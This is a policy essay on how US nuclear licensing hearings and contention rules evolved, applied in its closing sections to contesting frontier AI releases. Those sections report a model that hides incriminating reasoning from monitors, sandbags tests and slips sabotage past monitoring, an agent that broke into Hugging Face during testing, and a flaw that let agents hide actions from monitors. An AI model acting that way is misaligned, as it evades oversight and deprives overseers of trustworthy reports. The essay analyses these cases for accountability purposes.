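A hearing on an operating licence delays a plant only if it ends after the plant is ready. If the builders finish in June and the board rules in September, the hearing has delayed the plant by three months, even if it lasted five years. A hearing on a construction permit can hold up the whole project, but before the company has spent much. At 10 per cent interest, a year's delay costs $300 million on a finished plant worth $3 billion, and $5 million on a project on which the company has spent $50 million.

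Studies that measure the time from application to licence mix these cases and also count time the company chose to take. Growth in electricity demand fell sharply after 1973. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the decade, and slowed work on many earlier orders that they kept. Official studies in the late 1970s, such as the audit office's *Reducing Nuclear Powerplant Leadtimes* (1977) and the Congressional Budget Office's *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (1979), therefore covered construction as well as licensing.

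The NRC's forecasts after the Three Mile Island accident show how much estimates of licensing delay depend on the expected completion date. Early in 1981 the agency expected about a dozen finished plants to stand idle waiting for licences. Most of that predicted delay later disappeared, partly because the NRC shortened its procedures and partly because the builders finished later than they promised.

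Some delays were real, such as the one at Seabrook in New Hampshire. The plant was essentially complete in 1986 but did not receive its full-power licence until March 1990. Interest on the multi-billion-dollar project kept growing, and its main owner went bankrupt in 1988. Much of the dispute concerned evacuation, because part of Massachusetts lay within ten miles of the plant and the state refused to take part in the planning. The parties fought this out in the hearing, but the requirement for a workable emergency plan came from the NRC's own rules, which it had tightened after Three Mile Island.

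Research on reactor costs mostly points to causes other than hearings. Charles Komanoff, an energy economist, analysed 46 reactors completed between 1971 and 1978 and found that their real cost per kilowatt had more than doubled. He attributed most of the rise to stricter safety standards as the number of reactors grew. In a 2020 study in the journal *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues traced about 70 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Hearings could still have contributed, since challengers helped bring about some of the stricter standards, such as those for core cooling.

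The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia make it easier to separate delays caused by hearings from delays with other causes. They received their licences in February 2012 and entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the expected cost. The challengers had lost long before the reactors entered service. The NRC licensed 14 large reactors in that round of applications, and companies finished only those two.

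Supporters of reform have a better argument about the timing of hearings. In cases that the NRC announced before 3 December 2026, when its new hearing rule starts to cover new cases, a board generally hears evidence only after the staff finish their review. Each month of the hearing can therefore delay the final decision, and the NRC acknowledges that cases sometimes far exceeded its schedules. Orrick calls the process "formalistic, lengthy and costly". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025), also written in favour of reform, lists contested hearings, the applicant's readiness and the regulations themselves among the factors that affect licensing timelines, and argues that many of the slowest steps come from procedures that the NRC could change. Holding the hearing during the review would remove much of this delay.

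### Palisades and Long Mott

Palisades closed in May 2022, and its new owner, Holtec, soon decided to restart it. No American plant had restarted after closing permanently. In October 2024 Beyond Nuclear and four other groups asked for a hearing. NRC rules bar a company from running a reactor it has certified as permanently closed, and the groups argued that Holtec did not qualify for an exemption. They also said that Holtec had no experience running reactors and that the plant was in poor condition.

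The board found that the groups had standing but rejected all seven of their contentions by two votes to one, according to Exchange Monitor's *Three-judge panel rejects challenge to Palisades restart*. The staff had thought that part of one contention, on climate change, was admissible. The board later rejected five more contentions, four of them revised from the first seven. In 2026 the commissioners upheld both rulings, holding that an expert's "conclusory statements" could not support a contention (NRC order on Palisades). The groups could have offered more detail, but nobody cross-examined their expert or Holtec's engineers on the state of the plant.

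The staff had approved the restart on 24 July 2025, while the groups' appeals were pending. Holtec began loading fuel on 30 August 2026, according to news now linked from the American Nuclear Society's *Palisades gets a key green light from NRC* (2025), so the petition does not seem to have delayed the plant. Another board rejected a petition demanding new steam generators, and a third case ended in December 2025 when the petitioners withdrew.

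San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper filed five contentions against Long Mott, where the chemical company Dow wants four gas-cooled reactors to power a factory, and withdrew one. In September 2025 the NRC staff told the licensing board that narrow parts of three were admissible. Dow's subsidiary then added information on fuel testing, spent fuel and flooding to its application, and in December the staff changed their position. In January 2026 the board admitted part of one contention, on whether the company could pay for the plant, and split it in two. The company supplied more information in March, and by 25 June the board had dismissed both halves as moot (NRC order on Long Mott).

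The main Palisades petition, the steam generator petition and the Long Mott petition contained 14 different contentions in total, and boards admitted part of one. Waterkeeper never got an evidentiary hearing, but the application became more complete on several of the points it had raised. The company might have supplied some of this information anyway in answer to the staff. The link to Waterkeeper's challenge is closer for the new financial information, which came within six weeks of the board's ruling. Waterkeeper denied that this information answered its objection, and its petition for review was still pending in August.

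The NRC issued the construction permit on 9 November 2026. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency had met its 18-month schedule, according to the Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project*. Dow has yet to decide whether to build the plant and expects to consider only a preliminary investment decision in 2027, according to Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*.

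## How and why has the US narrowed its hearings?

Licensing boards admitted contentions far more readily at Comanche Peak in 1980 than at Palisades and Long Mott in the 2020s. Between those dates the NRC changed what a petitioner must show to get a hearing and what an intervenor can do at one, mainly through rules issued in 1989 and 2004. A third overhaul applies to cases the agency announces from 3 December 2026.

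### The rule of 1989

Until 1989, a petitioner had to explain the basis of each contention with reasonable specificity but did not have to offer evidence. The judges could not refuse a contention just because they thought it was wrong. In 1980 an NRC appeal board made the judges in the Allens Creek case in Texas admit a contention that a farm growing marine plants for fuel would do less environmental harm than the reactor. The appeal board reasoned that if the idea had no merit, the company could get it dismissed later by showing that no important fact was in dispute.

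The NRC thought this let people get a hearing first and look for a case afterwards. For instance, once a board admitted a vague claim about a plant's diesel generators, the intervenor could use discovery to search the company's files on them for a defect. The commissioners complained in a later decision that some intervenors had no case of their own and tried to build one by cross-examining the other side's witnesses.

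Under the August 1989 rule, a petitioner must support a contention with facts or expert opinion and show a genuine dispute on a point that matters to the licence. This can shut out challengers whose best evidence would emerge only after a hearing is granted. At Comanche Peak, Mark Walsh first called CASE about two years after the board had admitted the group's contention on quality assurance. If CASE had needed evidence like his in 1980, it might never have got a hearing, and Walsh would have had no intervenor to call. But few intervenors ever received such a call, and the NRC's judges and engineers had to spend time on all of them.

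### One contention that passed and one that failed

The NRC put the test into its present six parts in 2004. The 2006 case on renewing the licence of Vermont Yankee shows how it works. A local group, the New England Coalition, contended that the owner, Entergy, had no adequate plan for metal fatigue, which is damage from repeated heating and cooling. Engineers divide the number of cycles a part will go through by the number it can survive in tests, and a result above 1 is too high. If a nozzle will go through 300 startups and tests in air allow 3,000, the result is 0.1. If hot reactor water makes the metal wear out twelve times faster, the result becomes 1.2. Entergy's own application contained results above 1 for several parts, and the company proposed to deal with them later by refining the calculations, inspecting the parts or replacing them.

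The Massachusetts attorney general raised a different danger, that a spent fuel pool might lose its water and catch fire. Gordon Thompson and Jan Beyea, who had both worked on the Gorleben review, wrote the expert reports.

| The petitioner must give | Metal fatigue (admitted) | Pool fire (refused) |
|---|---|---|
| A specific statement of the issue | Entergy has no adequate plan for fatigue in certain parts | Entergy ignored new information about pool fires |
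| A brief explanation of the basis | Entergy's own results exceed the limit | Closely packed fuel could burn if the water drained away |
| A reason why the issue is within the scope of the case | Renewal is about how the plant will age | None that the board accepted, because an NRC rule already covered the effects of storing fuel in pools |
| A reason why it matters to a finding the NRC must make | The NRC must find that the owner will manage ageing | The rule had already made the finding |
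| Supporting facts or expert opinion | A report by Joram Hopenfeld, a former NRC engineer | Reports by Thompson and Beyea |
| A genuine dispute with specific parts of the application | The section on fatigue | Entergy's reliance on the rule, which the NRC allowed |

The state had better support for its contention than most petitioners have, but it was challenging a rule, which a petitioner may not do in an individual case without a waiver. The commissioners upheld the refusal in 2007. A federal appeals court agreed in 2008 that the state should instead ask the NRC to change the rule. Massachusetts had already done so, and the NRC denied the request that August.

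### The challenge of 1990

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) challenged the 1989 rule in court. It argued that petitioners now had to produce their facts before any discovery and before the staff published its safety evaluation and environmental statement, which might be the first documents to reveal a problem. A petitioner could file a late contention after reading them, but the judges could refuse it for reasons such as delay, however important the issue was.

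UCS had some reason for confidence, because in 1984 the same court, the D.C. Circuit, had held that the NRC could not keep the results of emergency drills out of a hearing while relying on them to grant a licence. But in November 1990 the court upheld the 1989 rule. Unlike in 1984, the NRC had not removed any subject from its hearings, and the judges found nothing in the Atomic Energy Act that barred it from asking for some evidence in advance. They left open what they would do if the agency used its rule on late contentions to exclude an important issue that nobody could have raised earlier.

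This was a reasonable reading of the Act, but each future petitioner then had to show that the rule had worked unfairly in a particular case. Courts seldom overturn such decisions, because they defer to the agency on whether a contention has enough technical support. In 2001 the commissioners described the contention rule as "strict by design".

### The rule of 2004

The next reform changed what happened after a board admitted a contention. The NRC said its *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) was meant to fit hearing procedures to different kinds of licensing and to make better use of the parties' limited resources. The agency was also expecting a wave of applications for new plants and licence renewals.

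Two statutes determined whether the NRC could relax its hearing procedures. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 prescribes a formal hearing, much like a trial, when another law calls for a decision "on the record". The Atomic Energy Act uses that phrase only for uranium enrichment plants and otherwise mentions just a "hearing". The NRC acknowledges that its predecessor, the AEC, once thought the law required formal hearings in every case, but the NRC now thinks the law requires them only for enrichment plants.

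In most cases the 2004 rule replaced discovery with mandatory disclosure. Within 30 days of a ruling that admits a contention, each party must hand over the relevant documents it holds, including any that damage its own case, and name its expert witnesses. An intervenor who doubts that operators can close a valve in ten minutes receives the records of any timed drills without asking. But she can't send the company written questions or question its engineer under oath before the hearing. At the hearing she may suggest questions to the judges, and may cross-examine the engineer herself only if they decide it is necessary for an adequate record.

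The NRC kept the older procedures for a few kinds of dispute, such as those that depend on whether an eyewitness is telling the truth or what somebody's motive was. An inspector's claim that his employer dismissed him for reporting defects could qualify. A dispute over Walsh and Doyle's pipe support calculations probably would not, since engineers can check a calculation without deciding whether its author is honest.

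The change helped small groups in some ways. Disclosure costs less than discovery, and a company's lawyers can no longer overwhelm volunteers with written questions. But losing cross-examination outweighs these gains. Although a judge could have asked the question that made Norman Lauben raise his hand in the core cooling hearings, judges have usually spent much less time than the intervenor looking for weak points in the testimony.

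Citizens Awareness Network, a New England group, and other organisations challenged the rule with the support of several state attorneys general. They argued that the Atomic Energy Act requires formal hearings and that the new procedures were too limited to qualify. In December 2004 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, upheld the rule in *Citizens Awareness Network v. United States*. Judge Bruce Selya found that the new procedures met the standard for formal hearings, so he did not decide whether the Act requires them. The Administrative Procedure Act does not give parties a right to discovery, and it guarantees only as much cross-examination as a full and true disclosure of the facts requires. The NRC's lawyers told the court that the agency's own test for cross-examination meant the same thing.

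Selya relied on that assurance. He thought the rule came close to the legal limit, and warned that a court could step in if the NRC refused cross-examination where it was needed. The challengers lost, but they gained an interpretation that intervenors can use against a board that refuses cross-examination too readily.

### The deadlines of 2024 and 2025

Hearings still waited for the staff's review under the 2004 rule. According to the NRC's slide presentation *Proposed Rule* (2026), petitions and rulings on contentions typically took about five and a half months. After the staff finished its review, the hearing and decision took another nine months or more. With an 18-month staff review, the whole process could last up to 27 months.

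Congress and President Trump have since set deadlines too short for that timetable. When a company applies to build an approved design at or next to an existing plant, the ADVANCE Act of July 2024 requires the NRC to finish its hearings within two years of docketing and to decide within 25 months. Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directs the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year, and to streamline its hearings. Section 3 of the order also directs the agency to weigh the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security alongside safety.

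The NRC began with small changes in November 2025, when it rescinded at once some procedural rules that it called inconsistent with statutes or duplicative, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' post *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). It proposed the larger reform on 3 March 2026 and published the final rule on 3 November.

### Three tracks

The final rule sorts contested cases by how complicated the application is, as the National Law Review explains. Standard proceedings cover reactors whose design the NRC has not approved and certain enrichment and waste plants. Focused proceedings cover licence renewals, early site permits, combined licences that use a certified design, and repeats of reactors already built and run. Expedited proceedings cover the simplest changes, such as some small increases in a reactor's power.

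The NRC expects contested proceedings to take about 11 to 13.5 months in standard and focused cases and less than six months in expedited ones. The agency has a separate deadline for deciding on the licence, usually 18 months for a standard application and often 12 for a focused one. The Vanguard USA gives 18 and 12 months as the length of the hearings, but those figures match the licensing deadlines.

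That is possible only because the evidence no longer has to wait for the staff. Matt Pociask, the NRC's general counsel, said a hearing could begin within weeks of a ruling that admits a contention, and that hearings would never be "the long pole in the tent". Judges must also rule on petitions and contentions by set deadlines, which they may extend only in extraordinary circumstances.

An earlier hearing could help intervenors, because the staff will not yet have concluded that the plant is acceptable and the company can still change the design cheaply. But intervenors must argue about an application that may change, without a safety evaluation to read, much as the objectors at Sizewell B did. In *Up & Atom*, Morgan Lewis tells its readers to expect more work early in a case. Companies can hire more lawyers for those months, but volunteer groups usually can't.

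Late discoveries are the harder problem. Each hearing notice now sets a Standard Hearing Completion Date. After that date, a contention that raises a new issue must meet the test for reopening a closed record, which the March presentation summarised as a significant safety or environmental issue that would probably change the outcome. If the date falls in month 13, for example, the staff might publish their evaluation in month 15 and disclose that they accepted fewer fuel tests than the application had promised. A resident who objects would then have to show that the missing tests would probably have changed the decision. Before the date, she would have had to show only that there was a genuine dispute about the tests and that she had raised it promptly on new information. The NRC argues, correctly, that it could not keep its deadlines if a petitioner could start a new dispute at any time,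 but the documents the staff finish last are the most likely to raise new issues.

### The staff's file and the petitioner's labels

The staff will no longer compile a hearing file (the main papers on an application), which the 2004 rule required in most contested cases. Their separate duty to disclose covered all documents that supported their review, according to the NRC's *Amendments to Adjudicatory Process Rules and Related Requirements* (2012). The March proposal would have generally ended that duty too, on the ground that most of the papers were already in the agency's online library. The final rule also confirms the common practice of leaving out unpublished drafts and certain internal communications.

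An intervenor can still find the application and official letters in the library, so she mainly loses the benefit of having someone else sort them. The exclusion of internal papers matters more. The citizens' groups learned which questions to ask by reading an internal memorandum in which Morris Rosen objected to the core cooling criteria. Petitioners can still request such papers under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency may refuse, or may not answer until after a hearing that starts within weeks.

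Petitioners must also name the legal requirement behind each contention and state whether they allege an inadequacy or an omission. Someone filing the metal fatigue contention today would cite the NRC's rule on how renewal applicants must deal with ageing and call Entergy's plan inadequate. The distinction matters because a company can usually end a dispute over an omission by supplying what is missing, as happened at Long Mott, whereas new documents do not necessarily resolve a claim that an analysis is wrong. This duty is fair, since a board has to know which rule the applicant allegedly broke, but a layperson may well mislabel the complaint.

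After public comment, the NRC dropped its plans to require organisations to hire lawyers and to have the parties argue the merits before a board rules on admission. The National Law Review reports that the basic test for contentions has not become stricter. The rule's supporters can fairly say that it mainly speeds up hearings without closing them.

Most of the expected savings go to applicants and the NRC, and about 5 per cent go to petitioners. In the March presentation, the net $51.7 million over five years consists of $21.5 million for applicants, $27.8 million for the NRC's judges, engineers and lawyers, and $2.7 million for petitioners, less $0.3 million to write the rule. The figures date from before the NRC dropped the two proposals, and they mostly count labour. For a company with a reactor ready to run, avoiding a delay would be worth far more than its share of these savings.

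### Issues that a rule has already settled

A strict test for contentions matters less when the NRC has already decided the issue for every plant. The agency examines the issue once, makes a generic finding and writes it into a rule, as it did with the pool fires that Massachusetts wanted to argue about. The public can comment on the rule and sue over it, but cannot reopen the finding in a licensing case unless the NRC grants a waiver for special circumstances at that plant.

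Settling shared issues by rule avoids repeated hearings. If the spent-fuel pools at 60 plants are much alike, 60 licensing boards should not each hear the same witnesses. The Supreme Court approved this method in 1983, when it let the NRC assume in every licensing case that buried waste would release nothing harmful. The drawback is that people are much less likely to notice a new rule than a new reactor. Few of the people who will live near a plant in 20 years read the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules, and those who do may not know that a plant will be built near them.

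Challenging the rule itself can work. In 2012 New York and other states persuaded the D.C. Circuit to cancel the NRC's finding that spent fuel could safely stay at reactor sites for decades after the reactors closed. The court found that the agency had not properly examined fires in spent fuel pools, or what would happen if the country never built a permanent repository. The NRC issued no final reactor licences or renewals until it had replaced the finding in 2014, so this one lawsuit held up more plants than any contested hearing did.

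In July 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against the challengers and upheld the NRC's use of a generic environmental analysis of severe accidents when it renews licences (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC's Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*). The estimates at Indian Point showed how far one site can differ from the median, which is a reason to be careful with generic findings. But once a regulator has examined accidents at a range of sites, it can reasonably ask a challenger to show what is unusual about one of them.

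New reactors came under a similar rule on 26 May 2026. According to the National Law Review's *NRC's Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026), the agency made generic findings on 100 of 119 environmental issues. It found, for example, that noise below 65 decibels has only a small effect. A neighbour who worries about noise must therefore show that the plant will be louder than that, or present significant new information. Another 17 issues still need a study for each project.

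In July 2026 the NRC proposed a further change, which would limit its environmental reviews to effects it has the legal power to prevent. That generally means radiation, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (2026). The proposal relies partly on a 2025 Supreme Court decision that agencies need not study the effects of projects they do not regulate. The reviews would no longer cover dust, noise or ordinary water pollution. They would also leave out effects like the closure of the road between Forest Grove and Center Springs, the one issue on which the Claiborne challengers finally won. States have objected to this plan more visibly than to the new hearing schedule. Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, has joined a coalition that opposes the agency's changes to environmental reviews.

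### Two older safeguards

Congress wrote the mandatory hearing and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards into law in response to a scandal over a planned fast reactor near Detroit. In 1956 the committee warned the AEC that there was not yet enough information to be sure the reactor could run safely. The AEC did not publish the warning and issued the construction permit anyway. The next year Congress made the committee a statutory body, required it to report publicly on each reactor application, and made the AEC hold a hearing even if nobody asked for one. In 1962 Congress limited the automatic hearing to construction permits.

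Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) points out that the Act does not specify the purpose of a mandatory hearing or how to conduct it. The NRC was therefore free to turn it from a check on the staff's finished review into an early public meeting. Residents will probably find an early meeting more useful. But the commissioners used to question their staff in public about the completed review, and the new policy does not replace that when nobody contests an application.

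Executive Order 14300 also told the NRC to cut the advisory committee to the minimum the law requires, and to limit its reviews to novel or noteworthy issues. The agency completed a rule on this in November 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society, and Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) describes the rule as a cut. The committee's letters have given outsiders a free, independent technical opinion that petitioners could quote to support a contention. If the committee reviews less, petitioners will have to pay for more of that expertise themselves.

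## What would a challenger contest in a frontier AI deployment?

Even under the NRC's strictest rules, a challenger has an application to contest and an agency that must rule on it before the plant can run. A challenger to a new AI model usually has no application to contest and no agency that must rule before release. A nuclear hearing also needs a legal standard, a published safety case, a rule on who may object, an independent body to hear objections, and some access to evidence. In late 2026, frontier AI has rough versions of some of these, but nobody has combined them into a procedure that an outsider could start.

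### Who decides on a release

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, decides for itself whether a model is ready to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research in sealed-off environments, use by its own staff, and release to customers), with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. An internal advisory group may look at the result, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. These reviews sometimes go against a release, and in the autumn the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI has no duty to announce a pending decision or wait for objections.

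In June 2026 the US government forced the AI developer Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports. Yet Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, officials already influence releases without having to publish an application, hear objectors or issue an order that a court could review.

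In September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) mentions no role for the public in the accord. The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire their external auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

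### What the law requires

American state laws come closest to giving a challenger a legal standard. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Under laws of this kind, a company largely writes its own rules and must then follow them, so a challenger can allege that it broke those rules, but not that they were too weak. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban.

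In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the California law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A licensing board could have settled what the framework meant. But only the attorney general can sue under the California law, for up to $1 million per violation, so the group could only complain.

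Two other California bills dealt with auditors, but neither would have let an outsider contest a model. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify developers, who would then have had some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and would have let people report an auditor's misconduct.

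The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel needs neither a pending licence nor standing to do this, so a dissident expert's best route in Europe may be to persuade its members. But the Commission does not have to act on an alert. Companies that build products on a model can formally complain about its provider. Members of the public can complain to national authorities, but only the Commission enforces the rules on the models.

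### The bills in Congress

Several American proposals made by early December 2026 would let the government stop an AI release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes the most drastic one, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* gives the terms of a draft bill Anthropic was circulating.

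| Proposal | Status | Who would test models | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, which would have to approve each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Under discussion in the House | Independent verification organisations | The government, though without binding federal safety standards |
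| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The same department |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers could pay | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asked |

Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for federal AI charters, released on 1 October, would also require approval for high-risk systems. It would put a public-interest advocate on each company's board, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

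The MONITOR Act is the closest of these to nuclear licensing, but Hashim and colleagues mention no public hearing in it or in the SAFE and FRONTIER proposals. A challenger might still be able to go to court, because the limit on appeals in *NRC v. Texas* comes from the Hobbs Act. If a licensing bill instead left appeals to the general statute on challenges to federal agencies, someone with standing could contest a model's licence without having been admitted to the licensing proceeding.

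None of this is close to becoming law. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if everyone votes. A licensing law would need either the signature of a president who has encouraged the industry to regulate itself or many Republican votes to override a veto.

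Licensing only public release would also leave some of the danger unregulated. In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test that used a model OpenAI had not released. Two congressmen introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. If so, it would probably not have covered the breach. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would also test models before internal use.

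### A contention against GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model writes out its reasoning as it works, in a chain of thought that OpenAI's automated monitors read along with its actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra controlled what it wrote there better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and sometimes got through sabotage tasks unnoticed. The system card called this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

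A challenger could draft a contention from these statements:

> OpenAI relies on automated monitoring to help catch harmful actions by GPT-6 Astra after release. Its own tests show that Astra can evade monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI has not shown how often its monitors would miss a harmful action by a customer's copy of the model, or that its other protections would be enough without the monitors.

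Under the NRC's six-part test, the challenger could easily state a specific issue and explain its basis, which is the company's own results, as in the successful metal fatigue contention at Vermont Yankee. The challenger also has supporting facts, but would need an expert to address OpenAI's caveats. The worrying results came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring. The company saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and in its other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules.

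The expert could start with that last claim. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour. But flags count only detected misbehaviour. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 90. If the monitor also catches 90 per cent of Astra's misbehaviour, 45 flags mean 50 incidents, half as many as Sol. If it catches only 45 per cent, they mean 100 incidents, the same as Sol. These catch rates are invented, and the rate would probably fall much less for a monitor that also sees the model's actions. But the overview does not include the real rate, and a board could have asked for it.

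The contention fails the rest of the test. It has to fall within the scope of a proceeding, and there was no proceeding. It also has to matter to a finding the decision-maker must make. The NRC had to find that Vermont Yankee's owner would manage ageing, but no American agency had to find anything about Astra's monitors. Under the NRC's new rule, the challenger would also have to name a legal requirement that OpenAI had broken, and could not. After the release, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, according to Fortune (2026), which suggests there was no such standard to break.

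Finally, the challenger has to dispute something in the application. Here the challenger accepts OpenAI's measurements and disputes only whether the model was safe enough to release. In the metal fatigue contention, the challenger could compare the owner's results with a limit of 1, but nobody has set a limit for how often a monitor may miss something.

The best substitute is a company's published framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to the models covered by the California and EU laws, and in some cases to internal use where a model might get round oversight. If such a framework set a minimum catch rate, a challenger could allege that the company had breached it. But the company could also lower the rate, because it writes the framework itself.

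### Standing without a location

The NRC's 50-mile presumption makes sense because the danger from a reactor accident falls with distance. A model that customers reach over the internet could help someone attack a hospital on another continent, so a geographic radius would not identify the people at risk.

Hugging Face could easily show harm, but it would still have to link that harm to the model under review. Most other challengers would have to rely on the probability of harm. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide. The rule added about 1 in 200,000 to each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer, and the group had nearly half a million members, so it could expect at least two of them to develop the disease as a result. A large organisation could make the same argument about a model if it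 had an estimate of the added risk, but there is no accepted way to calculate one.

The Canadian rule, which admits people with either an interest in the matter or useful expertise, fits AI better. It would admit a security researcher who had never suffered an attack. It could also admit so many people that they overwhelm officials, as happened with the Wackersdorf hearing, which drew 881,000 written objections. A board could reduce this problem by grouping similar contentions under one representative, as the NRC does.

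### Secrets

A challenger to an AI release has no right to discovery, and the Freedom of Information Act covers only what federal agencies hold. Developers also have better reasons for secrecy than most reactor manufacturers had. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, could run it without the developer's safeguards. An account of how a model evaded a monitor could help someone repeat the evasion.

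For the contention about Astra, though, the challenger would need only the monitor's test results and some supervised time with the model, not the weights. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review that shows this kind of access is possible. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit groups that study AI safety, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The researchers saw internal code and documents, talked to technical staff, and used devices that never left the building. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

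The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, which the company could redact. They could not independently disclose what the company removed. Developers also fear that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. A tribunal could issue protective orders, as American licensing boards did, and hear evaluators in private, but there are probably few qualified experts who are independent of the industry.

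### Insiders

California protects AI employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to their managers, the attorney general or federal authorities. It also forbids contracts that would prevent such reports. Connecticut has passed whistleblower protections too, according to Tam. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects some disclosures to the public when official channels have failed.

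These laws would not have covered everyone who mattered in the nuclear cases. Mark Walsh, for example, took his evidence on Comanche Peak to the campaigner Juanita Ellis. An AI engineer in California who went to a campaigner would fall outside the new law's special protection, as would many engineers who do not work on safety, though general employment law might help some of them. Nuclear workers also have specific protection for testifying in licensing hearings, and AI has no such hearings.

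Contracts have also kept people quiet, including Joseph Macktal. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the news site Vox exposed it.

According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that people in the industry had good reason to believe AI could end humanity by the end of the decade, and several former AI employees then talked about their own departures. A tribunal could do little with so general a warning, but much more with an engineer who could, for example, point to logs showing that a monitor had skipped a whole class of tasks.

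### A safety case that outsiders could attack

A system card reports test results and safeguards, but it need not argue from them that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Several researchers have therefore proposed that developers write safety cases, which must make that argument. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds: that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. The paper also suggests that regulators read each safety case beside a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, which public comments could help to build.

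This would have helped the challenger to Astra. OpenAI had put the model in its "Critical" category for cyber capability, so it could hardly argue that the model was incapable of serious harm. It had to rely on controls and the model's good behaviour, and monitoring supplies part of the evidence for both. In a safety case, OpenAI would have had to say how much it depended on the monitors, and the challenger could have disputed that claim.

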